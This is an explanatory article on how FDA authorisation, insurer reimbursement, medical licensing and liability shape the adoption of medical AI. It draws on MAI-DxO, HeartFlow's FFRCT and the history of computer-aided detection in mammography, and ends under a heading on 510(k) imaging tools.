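# How liability, licensing and reimbursement control the use of medical AI

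## The steps between a capable medical AI and its routine use

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's thinking, such as marking a suspicious shadow on an X-ray or proposing a diagnosis from a patient's history. In the United States, several outside bodies can stop such software from becoming a normal part of care or shape how doctors use it, and much the same is true in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. Public and private health insurers decide whether to pay for it. State medical boards decide who may practise medicine, and therefore who can sign a diagnosis. Liability insurers decide whose mistakes they will cover.

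A medical AI system can perform very well under test conditions (capability) for years before anyone uses it routinely on real patients (deployment).

### A high score on simulated patients

On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. The company's AI division presented the result the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency-department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

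*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains how the simulation runs. The researchers cut each published case down to two or three opening sentences. The player, either a doctor or an AI, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis. A language model (software that produces text) has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player specifically asks for it. If the player orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the player's diagnosis against the published one, and the researchers add up the price of the tests.

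This evaluation is much closer to medicine than a multiple-choice exam, but it leaves out a lot. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who have none. The system receives answers in clear clinical language, whereas real patients forget things and contradict themselves. The scoring ignores the risk and discomfort of a test, the wait for its result, and whether an insurer would authorise it. Nobody received any treatment, so the evaluation could not measure whether patients got better or worse. The 21 doctors in the 2025 study were all generalists, who might normally send such cases to a specialist, and the 2026 comparison also left out specialist teams.

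These caveats do not eliminate the 47-point gap, and the emergency cases partly answer the complaint that the system is only good at rare cases. The study is strong evidence about diagnostic reasoning, but not yet about what happens to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, but EconoTimes reported that the company gave no start date.

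### What 1,000 mammograms show about accuracy

Breast screening is the clearest example of why the missing healthy patients matter. Two numbers describe how well a screening test works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

In an illustration with round numbers, 5 of 1,000 women who have a mammogram (a breast X-ray) have cancer, and the reading has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 4 of the 5 cancers and misses one. Of the 995 women without cancer, it clears about 895 and wrongly flags about 100. The clinic therefore asks roughly 104 women to return for more tests, known as a callback, and only about one in 26 of them has cancer.

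Suppose a new program raises sensitivity to 100% and lowers specificity to 88%. It finds the fifth cancer, and its maker can truthfully advertise 25% more cancers found. It also wrongly flags about 119 women instead of 100, and the roughly 20 extra callbacks bring worry, further imaging and, for some of the women, a biopsy. Whether finding the extra cancer justifies these harms depends on how much harm it would have done if missed, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures. High sensitivity alone doesn't make a program useful, because a useless program that flagged every woman would also reach 100%.

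Most diseases are fairly uncommon (Knowable Magazine, 2026), so any test is used on many people without the disease and can raise many false alarms. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the hard cases, all of which involved sick people, so that figure is similar to sensitivity and can't be used to calculate specificity.

### Four gates, and a heart test that went through them

A developer with a capable tool usually meets the gates in this order.

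| Gate | Who decides | The question | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The FDA | Is the device safe and effective for its stated use, or equivalent to one already on sale? | The company may not market it for that use |
| Payment | The American Medical Association (AMA) for billing codes; Medicare and private insurers for coverage and price | Is this a service in its own right, and is it worth paying for? | The hospital or the patient bears the cost |
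| Licence | State medical boards, under state law | Does a licensed person answer for the result? | Whoever runs the tool risks a charge of practising medicine without a licence |
| Insurance against error | Liability insurers of doctors, hospitals and manufacturers | Can the insurer put a price on the risk? | The doctor, hospital or manufacturer carries any loss alone |

In practice, these steps don't always happen in this order. Some hospitals use a tool before any insurer pays for it, and courts become involved only after an injury, though liability insurers try to predict their judgments.

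FFRCT, heart-scan software from HeartFlow, is a useful example because it is well past the first two gates. When a scan shows a narrowed heart artery, the cardiologist wants to know whether the narrowing restricts blood flow. The cardiologist can measure this directly by threading a wire into the artery and comparing the pressure on both sides of the narrowing. The pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it is the fractional flow reserve, or FFR, and cardiologists usually treat a value of 0.80 or lower as significant. FFRCT estimates the same ratio from a computed tomography (CT) scan, without a wire.

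A device can take one of three main routes through the FDA. 510(k) clearance requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route, requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. FFRCT, a new type of device, took the De Novo route, and the FDA granted the request in November 2014. The evidence in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for FFRCT v. 1.4* includes the HeartFlowNXT study, which compared the software's estimates with FFR measured with the wire.

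Most AI devices have had an easier first step because they went through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. As of June 2026, none appeared to use generative AI, which includes language models. MAI-DxO runs on language models, so if the FDA treated it as a device, Microsoft would have trouble finding an older product to claim as equivalent.

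Payment for FFRCT took longer. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began paying for it in 2018, and *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (2024) identifies it as the first AI-enabled clinical software that Medicare reimbursed. According to HeartFlow (2025), hospitals billed for it under four temporary codes until the AMA replaced them with a single permanent one on January 1, 2024, more than nine years after the FDA's decision.

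A CPT code, the AMA's billing code for a medical service, does not guarantee payment. It gives hospitals a number to put on a claim, but each insurer decides whether to cover the service. Medicare leaves part of this to regional contractors, and HeartFlow's *FFRCT Coding and Billing Guide* (2025) has a section on their local decisions. Private insurers began covering FFRCT at different times. The managed-care journal AJMC lists Horizon Blue Cross Blue Shield first, then Anthem and Blue Shield of California, then Blue Cross plans in places such as Alabama and Nebraska. Some insurers may therefore cover a company's product while others do not.

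The process is also somewhat circular. AHRA's *AI in Radiology*, from an association of imaging managers, describes a permanent code as a mark of widespread adoption and established clinical usefulness, but hospitals are slow to adopt what no one pays for. Temporary codes and early private coverage gave FFRCT a way around this problem. The nine-year wait may have been prudence or simply delay, and the dates alone don't show which.

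Licensing rules have been less of an obstacle for FFRCT. HeartFlow's *Reimbursement Resources* cites AMA guidance that the software must augment a physician's decision-making. A physician reads the software's estimate alongside the scan and decides whether the patient still needs a wire in the artery. Because a licensed person makes the diagnosis, a medical board has little reason to object.

The physician's responsibility also makes insurance simpler. If a physician relies on a tool's wrong estimate and the patient is harmed, a court asks the familiar question of whether a reasonable professional would have done the same. Ordinary malpractice policies are designed for such claims. Hospitals commonly require proof of a policy before they let a doctor practise, so an insurer that excluded a tool from coverage could keep it out of a hospital even if no law prohibited it.

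### Legal bars and economic bars

When the FDA or a medical board refuses a medical AI tool, the law forbids the company to sell it or forbids anyone to use it in the refused way. When a health insurer or liability insurer refuses, the use is legal, but either no one will pay for it or no one will insure it. People often confuse these legal and economic barriers, and can easily take news that the FDA has cleared a product to mean that patients will get it.

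FDA-cleared AI for reading mammograms is already on sale, so the law does not prevent its use. The problem is that the existing billing codes for mammography already include computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. According to AuntMinnie's *Experts call for CPT codes for imaging AI reimbursement*, this may mean that a hospital cannot bill separately for newer AI. Federal law requires health plans to cover the yearly screening exam in full, but not the AI. Some hospitals absorb the cost to stand out from their competitors, while at others the woman pays. In a report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), the breast imaging specialist Sarah Friedewald objected that patients who can afford the AI get better performance, and called this "really not a fair way to implement AI".

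People with money can still get AI tools that insurers do not cover, but a lack of reimbursement can hold back far more tools than legal barriers do. Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* counted hundreds of cleared imaging products but only one permanent payment code for newer AI, with a second due the following January. Both codes are for heart imaging. The main reason the article gives is that most vendors have not run clinical studies showing a clear benefit for patients. If that is right, reimbursement decisions do some screening that FDA clearance does not, since a company can get clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to an older device.

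Gaps in the payment system can also be at least part of the reason a good tool is delayed, and they are a poor reason. Bunkerhill Health sells software that looks for calcium in the heart's arteries and aortic valve on chest scans, including scans that doctors ordered for something else. Until recently, Fierce Healthcare reported, Medicare had no way to pay for this kind of screening, and hospitals had to weigh the extra cost with no payment to offset it. A national billing code has since given Medicare a way to pay.

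### Assistive and autonomous AI

Assistive AI, such as FFRCT and CAD, produces output that a doctor must review before anyone acts on it. Autonomous AI produces output that stands without a doctor reviewing that case. The same program could be either, because the category depends on what the clinic does with the output and not on how well the program scores. Software that clears mammograms is assistive if a radiologist checks every one it clears, and autonomous if the clinic sends out the all-clear without that check.

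Autonomous AI faces more resistance than assistive AI at every step. The FDA needs evidence that an autonomous tool is good enough alone, because its errors reach the patient directly, whereas the maker of an assistive tool can argue that a doctor may catch its errors. Congress has also exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, which is hard for autonomous software to meet because it leaves the professional out. The FDA has still authorised a few autonomous systems, mainly for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

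The wording of billing codes can also exclude autonomous AI. AAPC, the medical coders' association, quotes the new code for software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, which covers the analysis "with interpretation and report by a physician or other qualified health care professional". A hospital that dropped the physician could not properly bill under it. Licensing is a bigger obstacle, because state law generally reserves diagnosis for licensed people and a program holds no licence. A malpractice policy covers the errors of the professional it names. If no professional looked at the case, the hospital or the manufacturer bears the loss, and an insurer has few past claims on which to base a premium.

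All this resistance assumes that a doctor's review catches the software's mistakes, which it sometimes does. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on lung scans where radiologists find 90%. He would keep the radiologists because they would find some of the nodules the AI missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would both miss only one nodule in 200 (10% of 5%). This best case for assistive AI requires the radiologist to accept all of the AI's correct findings and reject all of its wrong ones.

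Radiologists do not reliably catch AI errors. In one experiment described by Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong AI predictions. Researchers call this automation bias, which means trusting the machine over one's own judgement. Automation complacency is the loss of vigilance that comes from working with a system that is nearly always right, so radiologists may check a better tool less carefully. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the software. One who accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate is probably missing errors, and someone should discuss this with them. Training would also help, but more than a quarter of physicians in a 2026 AMA survey had received none on AI.

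## Computer-aided mammography from 1998 to 2018

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms has the longest record of any assistive AI. It went on sale in the United States in 1998, and ten years later radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare paid for. By 2015 researchers had compared mammograms read with CAD to mammograms read without it, more than 600,000 in all, and found no gain in accuracy. By then American insurers and patients were spending over $400 million a year on it.

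### The approval and its evidence

The first product was the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology, a small company in Los Altos, California. Mammograms were still on film, so clinic staff fed each one through a laser scanner. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) then searched the digital copy for masses and tiny specks of calcium, both possible signs of cancer. The radiologist read the films in the usual way, then switched on the software's marks and went back to each marked spot to see whether it needed follow-up. The device's entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database limits its purpose to helping the radiologist avoid oversights after the first reading.

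R2 applied for premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, in December 1997 and had it by June 26, 1998. The company had a commercial reason to like the strict route. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), R2 hoped the FDA would hold its rivals to the same standard and that those without enough money would drop out. (The FDA moved this kind of software to a less strict class in 2020.)

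The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported that the FDA's outside panel of radiology experts had backed the device unanimously. When the FDA (1998) announced the approval, it cited R2's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. With the device, radiologists found almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. Of the 20 they had been missing, about half showed signs that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half looked harmless. CAD was meant to correct oversights, so a gain of nearly eight would mean that it helped radiologists find most of the overlooked cancers.

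*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) covers 1,083 mammograms that led to a cancer diagnosis at 13 facilities. For 427 of these, the study also includes the woman's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had cleared. Panels of radiologists read the older films blind and judged that 115 of the 427 should have led to a callback. CAD marked the right place on 89 of those 115, or 77%.

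If the 427 later finds count as successes and the 115 as misses, the original radiologists had a sensitivity of 427 out of 542, or 79%. Had they acted on all 89 marks, they would have reached 516 out of 542, or 95%. But nobody in the study had to act on the marks, and the calculation assumes that a radiologist on an ordinary working day would pick out the one useful mark from all the useless ones. Burhenne and colleagues also checked for extra false alarms. Among 14 radiologists, the callback rate was 8.3% before their clinics installed CAD and 7.6% afterwards. The rate did not rise, but the same result would be expected if the radiologists were ignoring the marks.

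Some radiologists had doubts about CAD from the start. Edward Sickles, then chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He wondered who would pay the $179,500 list price plus running costs.

### A fee set by Congress

For more than two years after its American approval, few clinics had R2's computer-aided mammography system. According to AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*, about 200 American sites and 10 European sites had it in early 2001. The European sites mostly used it for research, although R2 had started selling it in Europe a year before the American approval.

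In the autumn of 2000 Congress was considering higher Medicare payments for new kinds of mammography, chiefly digital mammography, which records the image without film. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* lists the supporters as GE Medical Systems, Fischer Imaging and the Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patient advocacy group. GE, which sold a digital system and had been the main investor in R2's 1998 fundraising, would not confirm its involvement. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, opposed the bill, even though its members would have received the higher payments. It objected to tying payment to technology that no independent researcher had shown to be better, and told Congress that the provision would let "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decide what was medically appropriate.

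R2 also lobbied hard for coverage of CAD, according to Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, who was interviewed for MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). Health Imaging's *AIM: Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage* summarises a 2010 study in which Fenton and colleagues explained why they thought Congress agreed. Women named breast cancer as a top health worry, and few politicians wanted to seem to be denying them an advance in screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to weigh the medical evidence.

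Section 104 of the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act, passed in December 2000, added $15 to Medicare's payment for film mammograms that a clinic scanned and then analysed with computer-aided detection (CAD) software. HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare, applied the payment from April 1, 2001 in its memo *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). Medicare's limit for an ordinary screening mammogram was $69.23, so CAD raised the price by up to 22%. According to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, R2 was the only company with an FDA-approved CAD system for breast imaging at the time. The FDA approved a second product, Second Look, in January 2002.

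From 2002, CAD had its own billing code and was on Medicare's regular fee schedule. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the fee as $17.14 for 2002 and $19.13 for 2003. The 2002 figure looks like a misprint, because the two components listed for that year add up to $17.74, which fits the reported 7.8% rise.

### What a clinic stood to gain

Fenton said in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) that a practice needed about 5,000 mammograms to recover the cost of the equipment. With equipment at $100,000 and the 2003 fee of $19.13, the number is 5,227. In Fenton's 2007 study, described below, clinics read about 250 screening mammograms a month after installing CAD. A clinic of that size would have recovered its money in 21 months if every patient's insurer had paid the Medicare rate, and after that the fee would have been mostly income.

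The break-even point depends on the assumed price and fee. At the 1998 list price of $179,500, a clinic needed about 9,400 mammograms to break even, or just over three years at the same pace. In 2003, $3.31 of the fee went to the radiologist for considering the marks, and only $15.82 was for equipment and staff. Counting only the $15.82 raises the break-even point for a $100,000 system to about 6,300 mammograms. But CAD became cheaper. Mary Robinson of the manufacturer iCAD told MD+DI in 2010 that a system cost $50,000 or less and that Medicare paid $12 on average, which she called no "tremendous financial incentive". At $50,000 and $12, a clinic would break even after about 4,200 mammograms. These calculations leave out the time staff spent scanning films and the time radiologists spent looking at marks.

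CAD use rose quickly. Fenton and colleagues found that, in Medicare claims for women aged 68 to 89, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 4.8% in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports national Medicare data for later years. Radiologists used CAD on 39% of screening mammograms in 2004 (2.26 million of 5.73 million) and 74% in 2008 (4.31 million of 5.83 million). The 2008 share was higher in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%).

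The timing suggests that the fee drove adoption but does not prove it. Nafziger noted that better awareness or better evidence could also have persuaded radiologists. Digital mammography was spreading in the same years, and it made CAD much easier to use because it removed the need to scan films. Fear of lawsuits also encouraged adoption. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks high road marketing CAD device* described missed breast cancers as an area of high liability for radiologists, with judgments averaging $300,000. Still, the FDA had approved CAD nearly three years before Medicare's fee began, and in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than one in twenty of the mammograms Fenton counted.

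### Seven clinics before and after

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a large study of CAD in ordinary practice. It covered 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington State, Colorado and New Hampshire between 1998 and 2002. They linked these records to cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, including those whose mammograms a radiologist had cleared. Seven facilities started using CAD during the study, all with ImageChecker, and the other 36 never used it. One author owned shares in R2.

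These are the results at the seven facilities.

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD | Could chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks | 101 | 132 | No |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 | No |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 | Yes |
| Invasive cancers found | 2.98 | 2.63 | Yes |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found | 1.17 | 1.57 | Yes, but less easily |

Radiologists at the seven facilities read 31,186 mammograms with CAD and found about 131 cancers, compared with the 129 they would have found at their rate before CAD. That increase is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The radiologists also called back roughly 970 more women and sent about 90 more for a biopsy than they would have at their earlier rates.

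The share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) also rose, from 28% to 37%. DCIS consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct, and it usually develops much more slowly than invasive cancer. CAD is good at marking specks of calcium, which often accompany DCIS, so the increase makes sense. It could mean earlier detection, or more treatment of women whose disease might never have harmed them. The study did not follow women for long enough to distinguish between the two.

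Fenton and colleagues also estimated 157 callbacks and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. Dividing the extra callbacks in the table by the extra cancers gives about 620 callbacks per additional cancer. The estimates differ this much because each one divides by an increase in cancers found that is close to zero, so neither is reliable.

The facilities that bought CAD started with a lower callback rate than the other 36 (10.1% against 11.2%), so some of the increase could be a drift towards the average. But their rate rose past the average to 13.2%, and specificity was still lower with CAD after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients, radiologists and facilities.

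The study gives much weaker evidence on whether CAD finds more cancers, because only 156 women in the CAD period had cancer. The confidence interval for the detection rate of 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms runs from 3.51 to 4.98, and the top of that range is a fifth above the rate before CAD. Fenton and colleagues calculated that measuring the effect on sensitivity reliably would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

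### The evidence in CAD's favour

The radiologist Timothy Freer studied 12,860 women over one year at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported that CAD led to 20% more cancers found without an undue rise in callbacks. In studies of this design, the radiologist records a verdict, looks at the software's marks and immediately records a second verdict. Because each woman is her own comparison, differences between clinics cannot distort the result. But a radiologist who knows that the software will check the film may look less carefully before the first verdict, and the measured gain then includes cancers that the radiologist would otherwise have found alone.

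Larger studies compared CAD with a second human reader. Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, is standard in European screening but rare in the United States. Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms from a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina. Imaging Technology News reported that two radiologists had read about half of them and one radiologist with CAD had read the rest. Gromet concluded that CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity and added fewer callbacks than a second radiologist did. However, the two groups consisted of different women, who were not randomly assigned.

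The British trial CADET II, which Fiona Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, used random assignment. It enrolled about 31,000 women at three screening centres in England, and most had their mammograms read both by two readers and by a different single reader using CAD. Among these women, double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198. The callback rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with double reading.

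CADET II is the best evidence for CAD. It suggests that a screening service that already pays two people to read every mammogram, as Britain's does, could replace one of them with software and lose almost nothing. American clinics had only one reader to begin with, and they wanted to know whether one reader does better with CAD than without it. CADET II did not test this, because it had no group of women with a single reader and no CAD. It is reasonable to infer that if a second reader helps and CAD matches a second reader, CAD should help a single reader too. But this assumes that American radiologists would use the marks as the British readers did, and the Americans worked very differently. They called back about 9 to 13 women in 100, three times as many as in the British trial.

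Pooling the research did not settle whether CAD helped. In a 2010 editorial summarised by Health Imaging, Karla Kerlikowske of the University of California, San Francisco, used pooled estimates to argue that CAD would add 50 cancer diagnoses, 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women for every 100,000 women screened. A 2008 review combined ten studies and found significantly more callbacks with CAD but no significant gain in cancers found.

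Some of CAD's defenders also argued that comparing sensitivity was unfair to it, because researchers count a cancer as missed only if it is found within a year of screening. Suppose that, among 1,000 women, a radiologist finds five cancers, a sixth surfaces within the year, and a seventh grows so slowly that nobody notices it until later. Sensitivity is five out of six, or 83%. If CAD then reveals the slow cancer, sensitivity becomes six out of seven, or 86%. It has risen by less than three points, although 20% more cancers were found. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which would show the full gain.

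### A comparison of 625,625 examinations

Constance Lehman, then at the University of Washington, and colleagues published a study in 2015 that was nearly as large as Fenton had called for. It covered 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. A total of 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without.

Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant. The margin of error is much narrower than in the 2007 study. After adjustment, the data are compatible with CAD finding anywhere from 16% fewer cancers to 15% more, so a 20% gain like the one reported from Plano is unlikely in ordinary practice.

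Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds after a normal result, should become rarer if CAD catches what radiologists overlook. The rate was instead 0.76 per 1,000 with CAD and 0.62 without, again a difference that could be due to chance.

Unlike in 2007, CAD did not add false alarms. The callback rate was 8.7% with it and 9.1% without. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Perhaps radiologists using CAD had learned by then to dismiss its marks, which would explain why it showed neither harm nor benefit.

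The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup, and these radiologists had used CAD for most of their work, so the sample without it was small.

No study of this kind can rule out that the two groups of women already differed. Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, age, year and time since the last mammogram, but could not adjust for anything the registries did not record. Clinics may have used CAD more on difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it is. The clinics that bought it may also have changed their staff or equipment at the same time. None of these studies measured whether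 fewer women died of breast cancer, which is the purpose of screening.

For CAD to have had a sizeable benefit, however, chance and hidden differences would have to have masked it in study after study. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another of Fenton's studies, from 2011, in which CAD again led to more callbacks, with no better sensitivity and no sign of catching invasive tumours at an earlier stage. In 2014 AuntMinnie's *Study: Older women don't benefit from new breast technology* reported a Yale comparison of 270,000 older women over the years when CAD and digital mammography were spreading. Medicare was paying millions of dollars more, with no measurable effect on cancer detection. This evidence makes a benefit worth $400 million a year very hard to believe, though it does not prove that CAD was useless.

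### Why the test results did not carry over

Cancer is much rarer in a screening clinic than in a test set. If CAD did find 20% more cancers, it would find about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. The software put roughly two to four marks on each woman's mammogram, so to find that one cancer, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks and take the right one seriously. People who see thousands of false alarms get used to ignoring them. In a 2014 study, radiologists read digital mammograms with and without CAD, and the marks did not change their decisions.

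CAD can also make a reader less accurate when it marks nothing. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested this in Britain in 2004. Twenty readers saw 60 sets of mammograms with CAD's marks, and 19 others saw the same sets without them. Thirty of the sets showed a cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that CAD failed on half, either by leaving the cancer unmarked or by marking the wrong place. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers on which CAD had failed.

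The likely explanation is the automation bias described in the previous section, in which the reader treats an unmarked film as cleared by the computer. The experiment exaggerated the problem, because CAD misses far fewer than half of cancers in normal use, and the two groups of readers may have differed in skill. But a larger American reading experiment in 2006 similarly found that radiologists were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked.

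A radiologist can therefore ignore the marks CAD makes and still be reassured when it makes none. Both habits lead to missed cancers. The FDA's instructions were meant to prevent the second by having radiologists finish reading before they switched on the marks, so that the absence of marks could not influence them. In a clinic, nobody checks whether they have finished. R2's evidence depended on a careful first reading, which may have become less careful once CAD was routine.

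### The end of the separate fee

In 2015, clinics could still bill separately for CAD, using one code for screening mammograms and another for diagnostic ones (AuntMinnie, *New codes for DBT*). By then Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. In an editorial accompanying Lehman's study, Fenton asked whether it was time to stop paying for CAD.

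The AMA deleted the two CAD codes on January 1, 2017. EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer, told its doctors to instead use three new mammography codes that all included CAD. Folding the payment for an add-on into the price of the main service in this way is called bundling.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD at the start of 2017. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) bundled the payment in *Medicare Program; Revisions to Payment Policies Under the Physician Fee Schedule* (2016), the final fee schedule for 2017, published on November 15, 2016. According to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017), CMS's claims system could not yet process the AMA's new codes. CMS therefore kept three of its own older codes for 2017 and rewrote their definitions to match. HHS, the federal health department, then issued a notice telling clinics to use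 the AMA's codes from January 1, 2018. Sources often give 2018 as the date of the bundling, but only the code numbers changed then.

The new definitions cover a mammogram "including CAD when performed", so a clinic receives the same payment with or without CAD and no longer earns money by buying the software. The change did not save Medicare anything at first. AuntMinnie's *Proposed 2017 MPFS is a mixed bag for radiology* reported that CMS had proposed to bundle CAD without lowering its payment for the examination.

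### Which gate failed

The FDA approved CAD through its strictest route, but on a narrow claim, which was true, that the software can draw a radiologist's attention to something overlooked. The agency did not have evidence that radiologists in ordinary clinics would find more cancers as a result. Getting that evidence before approval would have been very hard. Fenton estimated that it took about 750,000 mammograms, and R2 was five years old and had just raised $11 million.

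Payment is a more likely explanation for CAD's spread than the FDA's decision. Only about 200 American sites had bought CAD after the FDA's decision alone, and it became routine after Congress gave it a fee. Because Congress set the fee by statute, Medicare's administrators never had to ask whether CAD improved care. They were able to make such judgments, since CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, later examined the evidence on virtual colonoscopy, a CT scan of the bowel, and refused to cover it for screening.

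Congress could also have used Medicare's payments to gather the missing evidence. By 2004 Medicare was paying for more than two million CAD readings a year, several times the number Fenton said a good study required. Congress could have made the fee temporary, or paid only clinics that reported their results to a cancer registry. Instead the fee lasted ten years after the 2007 study, and researchers had to work out CAD's effect from records that clinics kept for other purposes.

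Licensing and liability did not hold CAD back either. A licensed radiologist signed every report, and the threat of a lawsuit over a missed cancer was a reason to buy the software. In 2010, three years after Fenton's first study, Robinson told MD+DI that clinicians saw CAD as a "standard of care", which is also the legal test for malpractice. She worked for a manufacturer and had an interest in saying so. But if she was right, a radiologist who gave up CAD because of the evidence would have had to defend that choice if sued over a missed cancer.

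## What FDA clearance tests

CAD reached the market through premarket approval, a route that almost no AI device takes now. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports 1,614 devices on the FDA's public list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96%) came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Three-quarters of the list is radiology software.

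According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, staff find entries for the list mainly by looking for AI terms in a device's public summary or classification, so they can miss devices whose paperwork doesn't use those terms.

### Three routes to the market

Federal law sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls, the basic rules for every device, such as registering with the FDA. Class II devices also need special controls, which are rules for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices need premarket approval. These devices support life, are important in preventing serious harm to health or carry an unreasonable risk, and the FDA doesn't know enough to make them safe with general and special controls alone. Most AI devices are in class II.

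A 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is a company's notice to the FDA that it plans to sell a device. The company must wait until the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale that does not itself need premarket approval. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA therefore compares the new device with the predicate and does not ask again whether the predicate does patients any good.

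A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, however harmless it is. In a De Novo request, the company argues that the risks are low or moderate and that the device belongs in class I or II. The FDA then has to judge the device itself. If it agrees, it creates a new type of device, usually with special controls, and later products of that type can use the first one as a predicate. HeartFlow's software followed this path, and the FDA lists a newer version as cleared by 510(k) in July 2025.

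Evidence for premarket approval usually comes from clinical studies and has to support only the use on the label, so a product with a narrow label, such as CAD, needs evidence only for that use.

| Route | What the FDA concludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is about as safe and effective as an older one with the same use | Whether the older device helps patients, and so whether the new one does |
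| De Novo | For a new type of device, the likely benefits outweigh the risks | How it performs on patients, staff and equipment unlike those in the study |
| Premarket approval | The device's own evidence supports the use on its label | Whether that use leads to better health |

The routes also differ in how long they take. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, covers the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. The median time for an ordinary 510(k) was 170.5 days, while the two De Novo requests took 328 and 485 days. A company that could plausibly describe its product to fit either route therefore has a strong reason to look for a predicate.

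### A 510(k) for an imaging tool

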